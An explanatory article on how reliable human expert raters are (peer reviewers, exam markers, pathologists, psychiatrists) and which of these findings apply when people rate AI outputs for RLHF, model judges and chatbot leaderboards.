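# Which findings on human expert reliability transfer to supervising AI

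## What expert reliability research measured, and what judging AI asks of people

Expert reliability research measures how consistently trained people judge the same material and, when the right verdict is known, how often they reach it. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) describes a 1912 study in which Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers and compared the marks. Researchers have since run similar tests on journal referees, exam markers and doctors. Anyone who judges in this way is called a rater, whether the item is an essay, a biopsy or a chatbot's answer.

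Developers of AI systems now depend on raters too. They ask people which of two answers is better, whether reasoning is sound, or whether a program works. This work resembles marking or refereeing, so the older research should be useful. How well its findings apply depends on the conditions under which researchers collected them, and some of those conditions change when people judge AI output.

### How researchers test experts

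In most studies, either several experts judge the same item without seeing each other's verdicts, or one expert judges it twice, preferably after enough time to forget the first verdict.

Peer review, in which researchers advise on whether to publish a colleague's work, provides some of the cleanest examples of the several-experts design. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, duplicated a tenth of the submitted papers and gave the two copies to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This share is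 much higher than 23% because it leaves out the many papers that both committees rejected.

The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if borderline decisions count as agreement. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) helps explain why competent reviewers differ so much. It reanalyses an earlier run of the experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence organised in 2014 and in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers perceive it, the reviewer's usual generosity or severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they corrected for generosity, shared quality and individual opinion accounted for almost equal amounts of the variation (1.28 and 1.27 on their scale). The shared portion,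 about 0.50 here, is a form of intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters.

A cruder test resembles asking the same judge twice. *Beyond journals and peer review* (2013) reports second-hand that twelve published articles were sent back to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. Twelve articles is a tiny sample, and a journal may well use different referees the second time, so the result is better evidence about journals than about any individual's consistency.

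In grading, the item is a piece of student work and the verdict is a mark. Starch and Elliott received 142 usable replies and found marks as much as 35 or 40 points apart for the same paper. Brimi repeated the study with teachers from a single school district, all trained in the same scheme for assessing writing. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave one essay marks from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have widened the range.

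*What We Know About Grading* lists two follow-ups from 1913 in which Starch and Elliott found more disagreement over a mathematics exam than over the English papers, and still more over a history exam. They blamed the examiner and the method of examination rather than the subject. Data from England's 2017 exams show the opposite pattern for mathematics and English. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for the exams regulator Ofqual, estimates that the chance of a candidate receiving the grade implied by senior examiners' marks ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification down to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The two sets of figures are a century apart and measure different things, but they are a reason not to assume that a technical subject produces reliable marks by itself.

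Having the same expert judge a case twice is especially informative in diagnosis, because a glass slide does not change. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 American pathologists to sort skin biopsies into five classes, from harmless moles to the more advanced invasive melanomas. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without knowing it, and they gave the same class 66.9% of the time. They repeated 82.6% of their first diagnoses in the most severe class, but only 35.2% in the second-mildest.

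Reliability is far higher on other diagnostic tasks. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored fifteen tumour samples for a protein marker, then scored them again on a second day. Depending on the cutoff, 95.9% or 91.4% of the paired scores fell on the same side. The study design may explain some of the difference, because the question was simpler (above or below a threshold, rather than which of five classes) and the pathologists did not wait eight months before the second reading. A single figure for expert reliability would hide these differences in task and study design.

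### The basic measures on ten outputs

Suppose two raters check ten answers from a language model. Each rater either approves an answer as right or flags it as wrong. Somebody has already established which answers are right, and those verdicts are the answer key, which some papers call ground truth or the gold standard.

| Outputs | Answer key | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Approves | Approves |
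| 6 | Right | Approves | Flags |
| 7 and 8 | Wrong | Flags | Flags |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Approves | Approves |

**Agreement** is how often the raters give the same verdict, right or wrong. They differ only on output 6, so agreement is 90%. **Accuracy** is how often a rater's verdict matches the answer key, which is 80% of the time for A and 70% for B. Agreement is higher than either rater's accuracy because the raters make the same two mistakes, which agreement alone does not show.

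**Sensitivity** is the share of wrong outputs that a rater flags. Four of the ten outputs are wrong and each rater catches two, so both have a sensitivity of 50%. The **false approval rate** is the share of wrong outputs that a rater approves. It equals one minus sensitivity, so it is also 50%. (Some papers call this the false positive rate because they count an approval as the "positive" result.) For anyone relying on people to catch errors, the false approval rate matters more than accuracy. A rater who approved all ten outputs without reading them would have an accuracy of 60% and a false approval rate of 100%.

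Two raters will also sometimes agree by chance. A approves eight of the ten and B seven, so if they assigned those verdicts at random they would still agree 62% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance (here 28 points) by the maximum possible (38 points), which gives 0.74. The same calculation for the 2021 NeurIPS committees gives about 0.35. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists read 792 suspicious skin lesions and reached 0.70 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, although all eight agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions.

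An organisation can measure accuracy during ordinary work if it plans ahead. England's exam boards have senior examiners mark some answers in advance, then include them unannounced in each examiner's allocation, typically at a rate of about 5%. Rhead and colleagues based their estimates mostly on these hidden checks. The 2017 exams produced about 16.2 million records of them.

### Where human judgment enters AI

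Human raters shape many AI systems before anybody uses them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they use people's preferences as a proxy (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In the standard procedure, a model generates candidate answers and people compare them in pairs (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). The developers use those choices to train a second model, called the reward model.

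A reward model predicts which outputs people would prefer and expresses the prediction as a score. These scores replace human judgments for the rest of training, which adjusts the main model to earn higher scores.

The link between scores and choices is simple. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

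Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three to about 95%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices likely. The formula uses only which answer the rater picked, not whether it is correct. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the best-fitting scores will favour the wrong answer. Developers can't easily fix this by collecting more data, since *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes good preference data as expensive and slow to gather at scale.

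People also judge finished models. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a fraud-detection model, whose outputs developers can compare with the verdicts that professional analysts recorded on the same transactions. The analysts judge each transaction once, and their verdicts become an answer key. An answer key works less well for a model that writes essays or gives advice, because nobody can list every acceptable answer beforehand. Unless there is an automatic test, as there often is for computer code, someone has to read the output and grade it.

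Developers increasingly use a language model, called a model judge, to grade another model's outputs, a practice also known as LLM-as-a-judge. They like it because a model judge is much faster and usually cheaper than a person.

Human raters remain the standard of comparison for model judges. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Models have changed a good deal since then, but this kind of check is still common. *APRES* (2026) used the two-committee design from NeurIPS with models as the reviewers, and found them more consistent than the human committees. Both studies measured agreement, which doesn't establish accuracy, because a model judge can make the same mistake every time.

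Finally, people review AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. A reviewer can check the finished product, the record of steps, or both, but judging the product is a different job from judging the steps. Huyen points out that in chess it is easier to see who won than to say how strong a particular move was. The same is true of long agent tasks, where a program may pass its tests even though one of the steps was a bad idea.

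### Four conditions behind the human findings

Most of the human studies took place under four conditions so ordinary that researchers seldom had reason to state them: nobody had shaped the item to please its judge, the judge knew about as much as the producer, the correct answer eventually became known, and somebody could read every case. AI can disturb any of these conditions, so before relying on a finding, we can ask which of them it depended on and whether those still hold.

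A mole's appearance doesn't depend on how pathologists judge it, so studies of diagnosis almost perfectly meet the condition that judgments don't shape what is being judged. Studies of grading meet it only roughly, because students learn what earns marks. Brimi cites research criticizing American state writing tests for rewarding a set formula, which teachers then teach. Judgments shape the work even more directly in RLHF, where raters' preferences are the training signal. The question for each finding is whether it would hold for work produced by a system that has already learned from judgments like the rater's.

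In research on expert reliability, the judges usually knew at least as much as the people whose work they judged. Reviewers are the authors' peers. Brimi quotes the writing scholar Peter Elbow's remark that a teacher tends to understand the topic better than the student who is trying to explain it. Huyen compares judging a stronger AI system to a student marking the teacher's solution. Research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can judge systems more capable than they are, starts from that reversal. The test for whether a finding transfers despite this difference is whether it depends on a rater who could have spotted the error unaided.

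Several of the human studies lacked an independent measure of the right answer. Elmore and colleagues scored their pathologists mainly against the consensus of three experienced colleagues rather than patients' later outcomes. Haggenmüller and colleagues used their panel's majority verdict or, in the 72 cases without a majority, the decision of its most experienced member. The English exam boards' systems record one correct mark for each answer, even though several may be legitimate. NeurIPS had no answer key, so Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. They found no detectable relation among accepted papers but some relation among rejected ones. In practice, the right answer was often whatever better-qualified people decided. People judging AI may not have even that. A faulty program may crash the same afternoon, but a bad outcome may never be traced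 to the strategic advice that caused it.

The condition that experts read what they judge is easy to overlook because human institutions were built around it. Each pathologist in the Elmore study had about a week to review 48 slides. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions in 2021, and nearly every paper got at least three reviews. An AI system can summarise a book in seconds, but a person who wants to check the summary properly may have to read the book. Huyen notes that teams can save money by checking only a subset of outputs, at the risk of missing failures in the rest. Findings about how well experts judge what they read then apply only to the outputs that someone read.

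## Choosing the raters and the form of the question

Before testing raters, an organisation has to decide who they will be, what question they will answer and what scale they will use. Exam boards have tried several options for each, and developers who collect ratings of AI outputs mostly choose among the same options.

### Rubrics and second markers

The usual way to make raters consistent is to give them a rubric, a written description of what work at each level looks like. Exam boards call this a mark scheme. They also run a procedure called standardisation. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a way to make marking as reliable as possible.

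A rubric reduces the influence of personal taste but doesn't eliminate it. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, treat a mark as the product of the mark scheme and the examiner's own error and bias in interpreting it. The examiner still has to decide whether an argument counts as "well developed". The teachers in Brimi's study disagreed widely even though they used the same scheme.

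In double marking, two examiners mark the same exam script separately, and the board averages their marks or, if the marks differ widely, sends the script to a third person. AI developers do much the same when they collect several ratings of each output. A second marker can catch slips and show that the first is unusually harsh, but can't reveal a misreading of the rubric that both share.

Whitehouse and Pollitt recommend raters who teach at the level they are judging. The nearest equivalent for AI is someone who regularly does the task in question, such as a programmer who reviews other people's code for a living.

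### Comparing two pieces of work

In comparative judgment, raters choose the better of two pieces of work instead of marking each one, and software turns many such choices into a scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt point out that a rater's severity no longer matters, because a harsh rater is equally harsh on both pieces.

The usual way to build the scale is with the Bradley-Terry model, which also turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices. Each essay has a strength instead of a score, and the chance that essay A beats essay B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a − b.

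A one-unit lead multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7, which gives the 73% chance mentioned earlier. A two-unit lead multiplies the odds by 7.4, which gives 88%. If a harsh rater lowers both essays' scores by h, the difference (a − h) − (b − h) is still a − b, so the prediction stays the same. Because the software fits all the choices together, it can place two essays on one scale even if nobody compared them directly.

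A scale built from pairwise comparisons has no fixed zero. Adding ten to every strength changes no prediction, so the results show which essay is better but not whether any of them is good enough. An exam board can get round this by mixing in scripts whose grades it already knows. The problem is easier to miss with AI outputs. If two answers cite the same invented court case, a rater who must choose between them will still pick one, and the data will not show that both were wrong.

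Comparative judgment's reputation for high reliability may come partly from having many raters see each essay, which would make almost any method look more reliable. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* examines this using 150 essays from England's exams for 16-year-olds, which examiners had both marked and compared. A developer who finds pairwise votes more reliable than scores should first check that both methods used the same number of readings per output.

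### How the choice of pairs inflates reliability

A set of 150 essays contains 11,175 possible pairs, too many to judge, so raters see only a selection. Choosing pairs at random wastes effort on those where one essay is obviously better. Adaptive comparative judgment instead uses the results so far to pair essays of similar quality. Its reported reliability can be very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt got 0.97 from 23 raters judging 564 essays.

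That number is a scale separation reliability, which people interpret as the share of variation in the estimated strengths that reflects real differences between the essays. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated how adaptive pairing affects it and found that values above 0.8 could come from random data, in which there was nothing to measure.

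For example, suppose twenty essays are equally good and raters choose between them by tossing a coin. Ten essays win their first comparison. An adaptive system will then tend to match winners with winners and losers with losers, so few later comparisons test whether the winners really are better than the losers. The gap created by chance remains and is scored as a real difference in quality.

Adaptive pairing also raised the reported reliability for real essays without producing a more accurate ranking. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, reported a reliability of 0.97 from adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when raters compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing gave 0.70, yet its scale matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scale did.

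*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that these concerns led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. It also reports that Swiss tournaments, which match competitors with similar records, can make the bias much worse, and that the bias may affect the order of the items as well as the reliability figure.

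Chatbot rankings on public leaderboards could have the same problem. Many of these sites show users two answers, ask which is better and fit a Bradley-Terry model or something close to it. The essay studies suggest that the risk depends on whether the site matches chatbots by their current rank and on how many votes each chatbot has. An essay might get a few dozen comparisons, while an established chatbot may have thousands of votes, enough to outweigh early luck. Inflation on the scale of the essay studies therefore seems unlikely at the top of a busy leaderboard. The risk is much closer to that in the essay studies for a new chatbot that has few votes and is matched mainly against others of similar rank.

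This is an inference from exam research, but a leaderboard's operators could easily check it by copying Bramley and Wheadon. They would replace the real votes with coin tosses, keep the pairing rule, and see how much confidence the software reports. They could also check split-halves reliability, which Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list with scale separation as one of two widely used estimates. To do this, they would divide the raters into two groups, build a scale from each, and measure how well the scales match. In an adaptive system, each group should have its own pairing process so that early luck in one doesn't affect the other.

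### Whether raters agree with themselves

Raters who change their minds at random cannot produce a stable scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such changes in two datasets of human feedback on 100-point scales. People score chatbots' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers paired similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a conflict when the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

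Much of the PRISM figure may reflect people scoring different answers differently, which isn't inconsistent. The same table lists only 136 conflicts among 683 pairs, or 19.9%. An appendix reports conflicts in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the median seems to come from this larger pool. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts concerned the same answer. The rest involved different answers, nearly always to an identical prompt.

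The solid evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The two scores in each case differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often.

PluriHarms gives a better idea of the rate, because three of its seven prompt pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those pairs, 70.8% of the double ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Some of the change may still be reasonable, because raters as a group scored the first wording about 15 points higher, which suggests that many saw a real difference between requests the researchers considered equivalent.

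Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so these traits are little help in recruiting consistent raters. Dropping the inconsistent raters afterwards can change the results. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, using only that half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts.

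The measure behind this last result is also debatable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within one harm theme with how much they vary across random prompts, so someone who carefully separates mild from severe cases within a theme will look less consistent than someone who rates them all as equally harmful.

Repeating items is a more direct test, and it is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

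### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Raters can also be consistent in their own scoring and still disagree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists who differed in specialty and theoretical orientation. The researchers wrote prompts about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes learning the rubric and discussing practice cases. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it, producing 8,640 scores in all.

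The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the answer conveyed the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening. By the convention Jafari and colleagues use, anything below 0.40 is poor. With all factors pooled, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers.

According to the paper's abstract, the experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The detailed figures mostly support this. Scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal ideation, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD, but the average was also 0.60 on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but the experts agreed least on some of the cases where a bad answer could do the most damage.

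An ICC also falls when the items are alike, even if the raters give similar scores. The strictest psychiatrist, Rater C, averaged 3.64 and the most generous, Rater A, averaged 4.19, so all three probably thought most of the answers were fairly good. The same raters would have produced higher ICCs if the set had included some terrible answers. The low figures are still a problem for a developer who wants to choose between decent answers, as training on human preferences usually requires.

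The direction of the disagreements is more revealing than their size. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries factor, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4.

The three psychiatrists had all read the answers correctly, but interviews afterwards showed that they judged them by different standards. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. B cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold one would make them close the chat.

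### Facts and standards

Raters who disagree about a fact, such as whether an answer gives the correct number for a crisis line, could in principle settle it by checking. But A and C disagreed about a standard, so they could agree on exactly what an answer said and still score it differently.

Averaging handles these two kinds of disagreement very differently. We can write a rater's score as

score = shared judgment of the answer + effect of the rater's own standard + slip.

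If slips are independent and as likely to raise a score as to lower it, they largely cancel out when many raters score the same answer. But if the raters apply different standards, the average score still depends on the mix of standards on the panel.

An answer might recommend a therapist without mentioning that an AI wrote it. If everyone with A's standard scores it 4 on boundaries and everyone with C's scores it 2, a panel with ten of each gives an average of 3, a score that nobody chose. With fifteen of A's kind and five of C's, the same answer averages 3.5. A panel of a thousand would estimate the average more precisely but wouldn't help settle whether AI systems should have to identify themselves. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. That seems right, since whoever recruits the panel sets the policy, probably without noticing.

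Subtracting each rater's average, as Cortes and Lawrence did with conference reviewers, only corrects for how generous or severe a rater is overall, but C's standard concerned one particular feature of an answer. Pairwise comparison has the same limit. A and C might well choose differently between a warm reply with no disclaimer and a stiff one that begins with a disclaimer, however harsh or lenient each is in general.

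The psychiatrist study used only three raters, all trained in the United States, and one rater's rule about disclaimers accounts for much of the most striking result. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual raters' inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, with replication still to come. A larger panel would usefully show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, but it wouldn't make the standards compatible.

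A second objection is that the rubric was too loose. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgment and agreement would require one expert to give up a defensible view. They are right about the experts' views, but they may underrate what a rubric can do. C's rule is easy to write down. The boundaries factor could be replaced with two factual questions, whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it points to professional help. A and C would probably agree on both almost every time. The developer would then have to decide openly whether a missing disclaimer should lower the score.

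That approach won't work for everything, since a checklist for warmth would probably miss most of it. For factors like warmth, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin, then labelling the scores by approach instead of merging them. They also suggest sending the answers experts disagree on most to closer human review.

### Signs of a badly posed question

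Some faults in a question can be seen in the ratings before anyone has an answer key. One sign is a rater who hardly uses the scale. C's 332 identical scores show that a five-point question about boundaries had become a pass-or-fail test, which nearly every answer failed. Another sign is a pair of questions whose scores are closely correlated. The psychiatrists scored the severity of potential harm separately from its likelihood, but the correlation between the two was 0.91, so the second question added very little.

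People can even confuse which end of a scale is good. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interpret high scores on the two harm factors as more harm. Rater C averaged above 4.7 on both, so C thought the answers were either very safe or very dangerous, depending on which description is correct. A few practice items with an obvious right score, such as a reply that encourages self-harm, would show whether all the raters are using the scale in the same direction.

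Repeating items can reveal that a question has no sensible answer. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of their 44 identical-item conflicts as non-attitudes, meaning answers people give only because they were asked, without having a real opinion. The classification was partly interpretive, but it is hard to imagine anyone having a stable preference about that greeting. By contrast, a rater who gives the same unusual score every time is probably applying a standard that is missing from the rubric.

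Forced choices have a different fault. They produce a winner even when raters would have accepted several answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three answers separately. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and at least two answers each won majority approval on 79% of them. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

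The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. Chua and colleagues also collected written reasons, which are better evidence that people saw merit in more than one answer. A developer who plans to use forced choices could run a small pilot that adds two options, "both are acceptable" and "neither is", and count how often raters pick them.

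## Testing accuracy as well as agreement

Once raters are answering the same question, the next step is to check whether their verdicts match. This is easy because it needs no answer key, but it can mislead, as in the ten-output example, where both raters missed the same two errors. To learn whether raters catch errors, an organisation has to give them some items whose errors it already knows.

### Perfect agreement with most flaws missed

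Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose two pairs of raters check the same 100 outputs, 10 of which contain a flaw. No rater flags a sound output. In the first pair, both raters catch the same two flaws. In the second, each rater catches six flaws, four of which the other rater also catches.

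| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws each rater catches | 2 | 6 |
| Flaws both raters catch | 2 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 100% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 96.1% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity of each rater | 20% | 60% |
| Flaws at least one rater catches | 2 | 8 |

Each rater in the second pair flags 6% of the outputs, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.7%. Their observed agreement is 96%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65.

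Someone choosing raters by kappa would hire the first pair, even though each of its raters approves eight of the ten flawed outputs. The second pair has a lower kappa because of four flaws that only one rater caught. Those disagreements are useful because they show which outputs to check again.

Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about peer review. Two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would be consistent but wrong. If committees will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

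Kappa is still worth calculating, because raw agreement can be high simply because flags are rare. At NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers could flag papers for ethical review, and two sets of committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. The two sets agreed on 96% of the papers, since both left nearly every paper unflagged, but kappa is only about 0.11.

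### Low agreement limits accuracy

Although high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, low agreement limits how accurate a typical rater can be. Reliability, like the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the part all the raters share. If each rater's own errors are unrelated to the truth, then

correlation of a rating with the truth = correlation of the shared part with the truth × √reliability.

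The first term on the right can't be more than 1, so the product can't be more than √reliability. A rating with a reliability of 0.30 therefore can't have a correlation with the truth higher than about 0.55, however sound the raters' shared judgment is. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers had a reliability of no more than 0.30 on any factor.

Accuracy can fall well below this ceiling. The first pair of raters in the table is perfectly reliable, so its ceiling is 1, but each rater's flags correlate only 0.43 with the real flaws. The second pair has a ceiling of 0.80 and reaches a correlation of 0.76.

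The ceiling also describes a typical member of the pool. If one rater applies the right standard while the others apply a wrong one, that rater could be very accurate even though the group's reliability is poor. Agreement data can't identify that rater, but an answer key can if its writers have settled which standard is right.

### Citations as an answer key

The NeurIPS experiments are mainly evidence about agreement. Kappa was about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. Committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" slot and the other chose 25. Only three papers were chosen by both, giving a kappa of about 0.08. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

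The second review uncovered some apparent errors. The organisers had decided to accept any duplicated paper that at least one committee recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for this reason, including one that a committee had picked for a spotlight. Nobody knows how many fatal flaws both committees missed.

Comparing the 2014 scores with later citations tests accuracy more broadly. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result. The correlation was only 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace. The most cited of those rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

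Disagreement between reviewers is probably only part of the explanation. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, so the highest correlation we could expect between one committee's scores and any other measure was about 0.74 across all the duplicated papers. That limit would be lower among accepted papers alone, because their scores were all fairly high, leaving less real variation to detect.

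Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are too weak a measure of quality to establish this. They measure attention from other researchers and, as the paper acknowledges, miss adoption in industry or public policy. A rigorous paper on an unfashionable topic may receive few citations. The main review score was also meant to measure quality rather than influence. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact correlated with citations at 0.16, which is stronger than the correlation for the main score but still weak.

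The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. If they are right, a conference that chose its reviewers by how well they predicted citations would partly be selecting for a taste for clear writing. A developer who tested raters against users' later thumbs-up votes could have the same problem.

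### Errors planted in research papers

In a planted-error test, the testers insert the errors themselves, so they don't have to search for an outcome measure. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, a sensitivity of 25%. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, a survey by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, reports that 10% of the reviewers found at least four of the weaknesses and 16% found none. *The Peer Review Process* reports that nobody found more than five.

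Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers did better when they couldn't see the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither change made a detectable difference. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the study. The researchers combined its results with those of a similar group that did know, and the average was 1.9, so it seems unlikely that reviewers did badly just because they were treating the task as an exercise.

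Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or between 29% and 33%. Some reviewers had training after the first paper, but it had little effect. Individuals varied a great deal, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58.

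Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. A single sensitivity figure therefore depends partly on which errors the testers chose.

These averages count the errors reviewers wrote down, which may be fewer than they noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in one of the *BMJ* tests without knowing it. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. They never asked, and she was sure many other reviewers did much the same. Richard Smith, who had edited the *BMJ*, replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong.

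The results suggest that early stopping is at most part of the explanation. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't. For each paper, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected it identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Someone who stops after finding a fatal flaw will nearly always recommend rejection, so early stopping can't explain why reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found so few errors. It also can't explain why 16% of reviewers in the earlier test found none.

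Greenhalgh does have a point about scoring. A rater who finds one fatal flaw and stops has done the job if the task is to decide whether to approve an output, but every missed flaw matters if someone will use the rater's report to repair the output.

### Checking criticisms one at a time

Researchers have mostly tested AI reviewers by checking whether their scores or verdicts match those of human reviewers. Agreement is a poor standard when human committees disagree so much. Two reviews can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, even when one review's reasons are bad.

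Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists check individual criticisms instead. The criticisms came from the original human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and from reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI models. The scientists worked in the papers' subfields and spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant and had enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

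| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewer made the fewest mistakes, but GPT-5.2 had the largest share of criticisms that were correct, important and well supported. Comparing verdicts would not have shown this difference.

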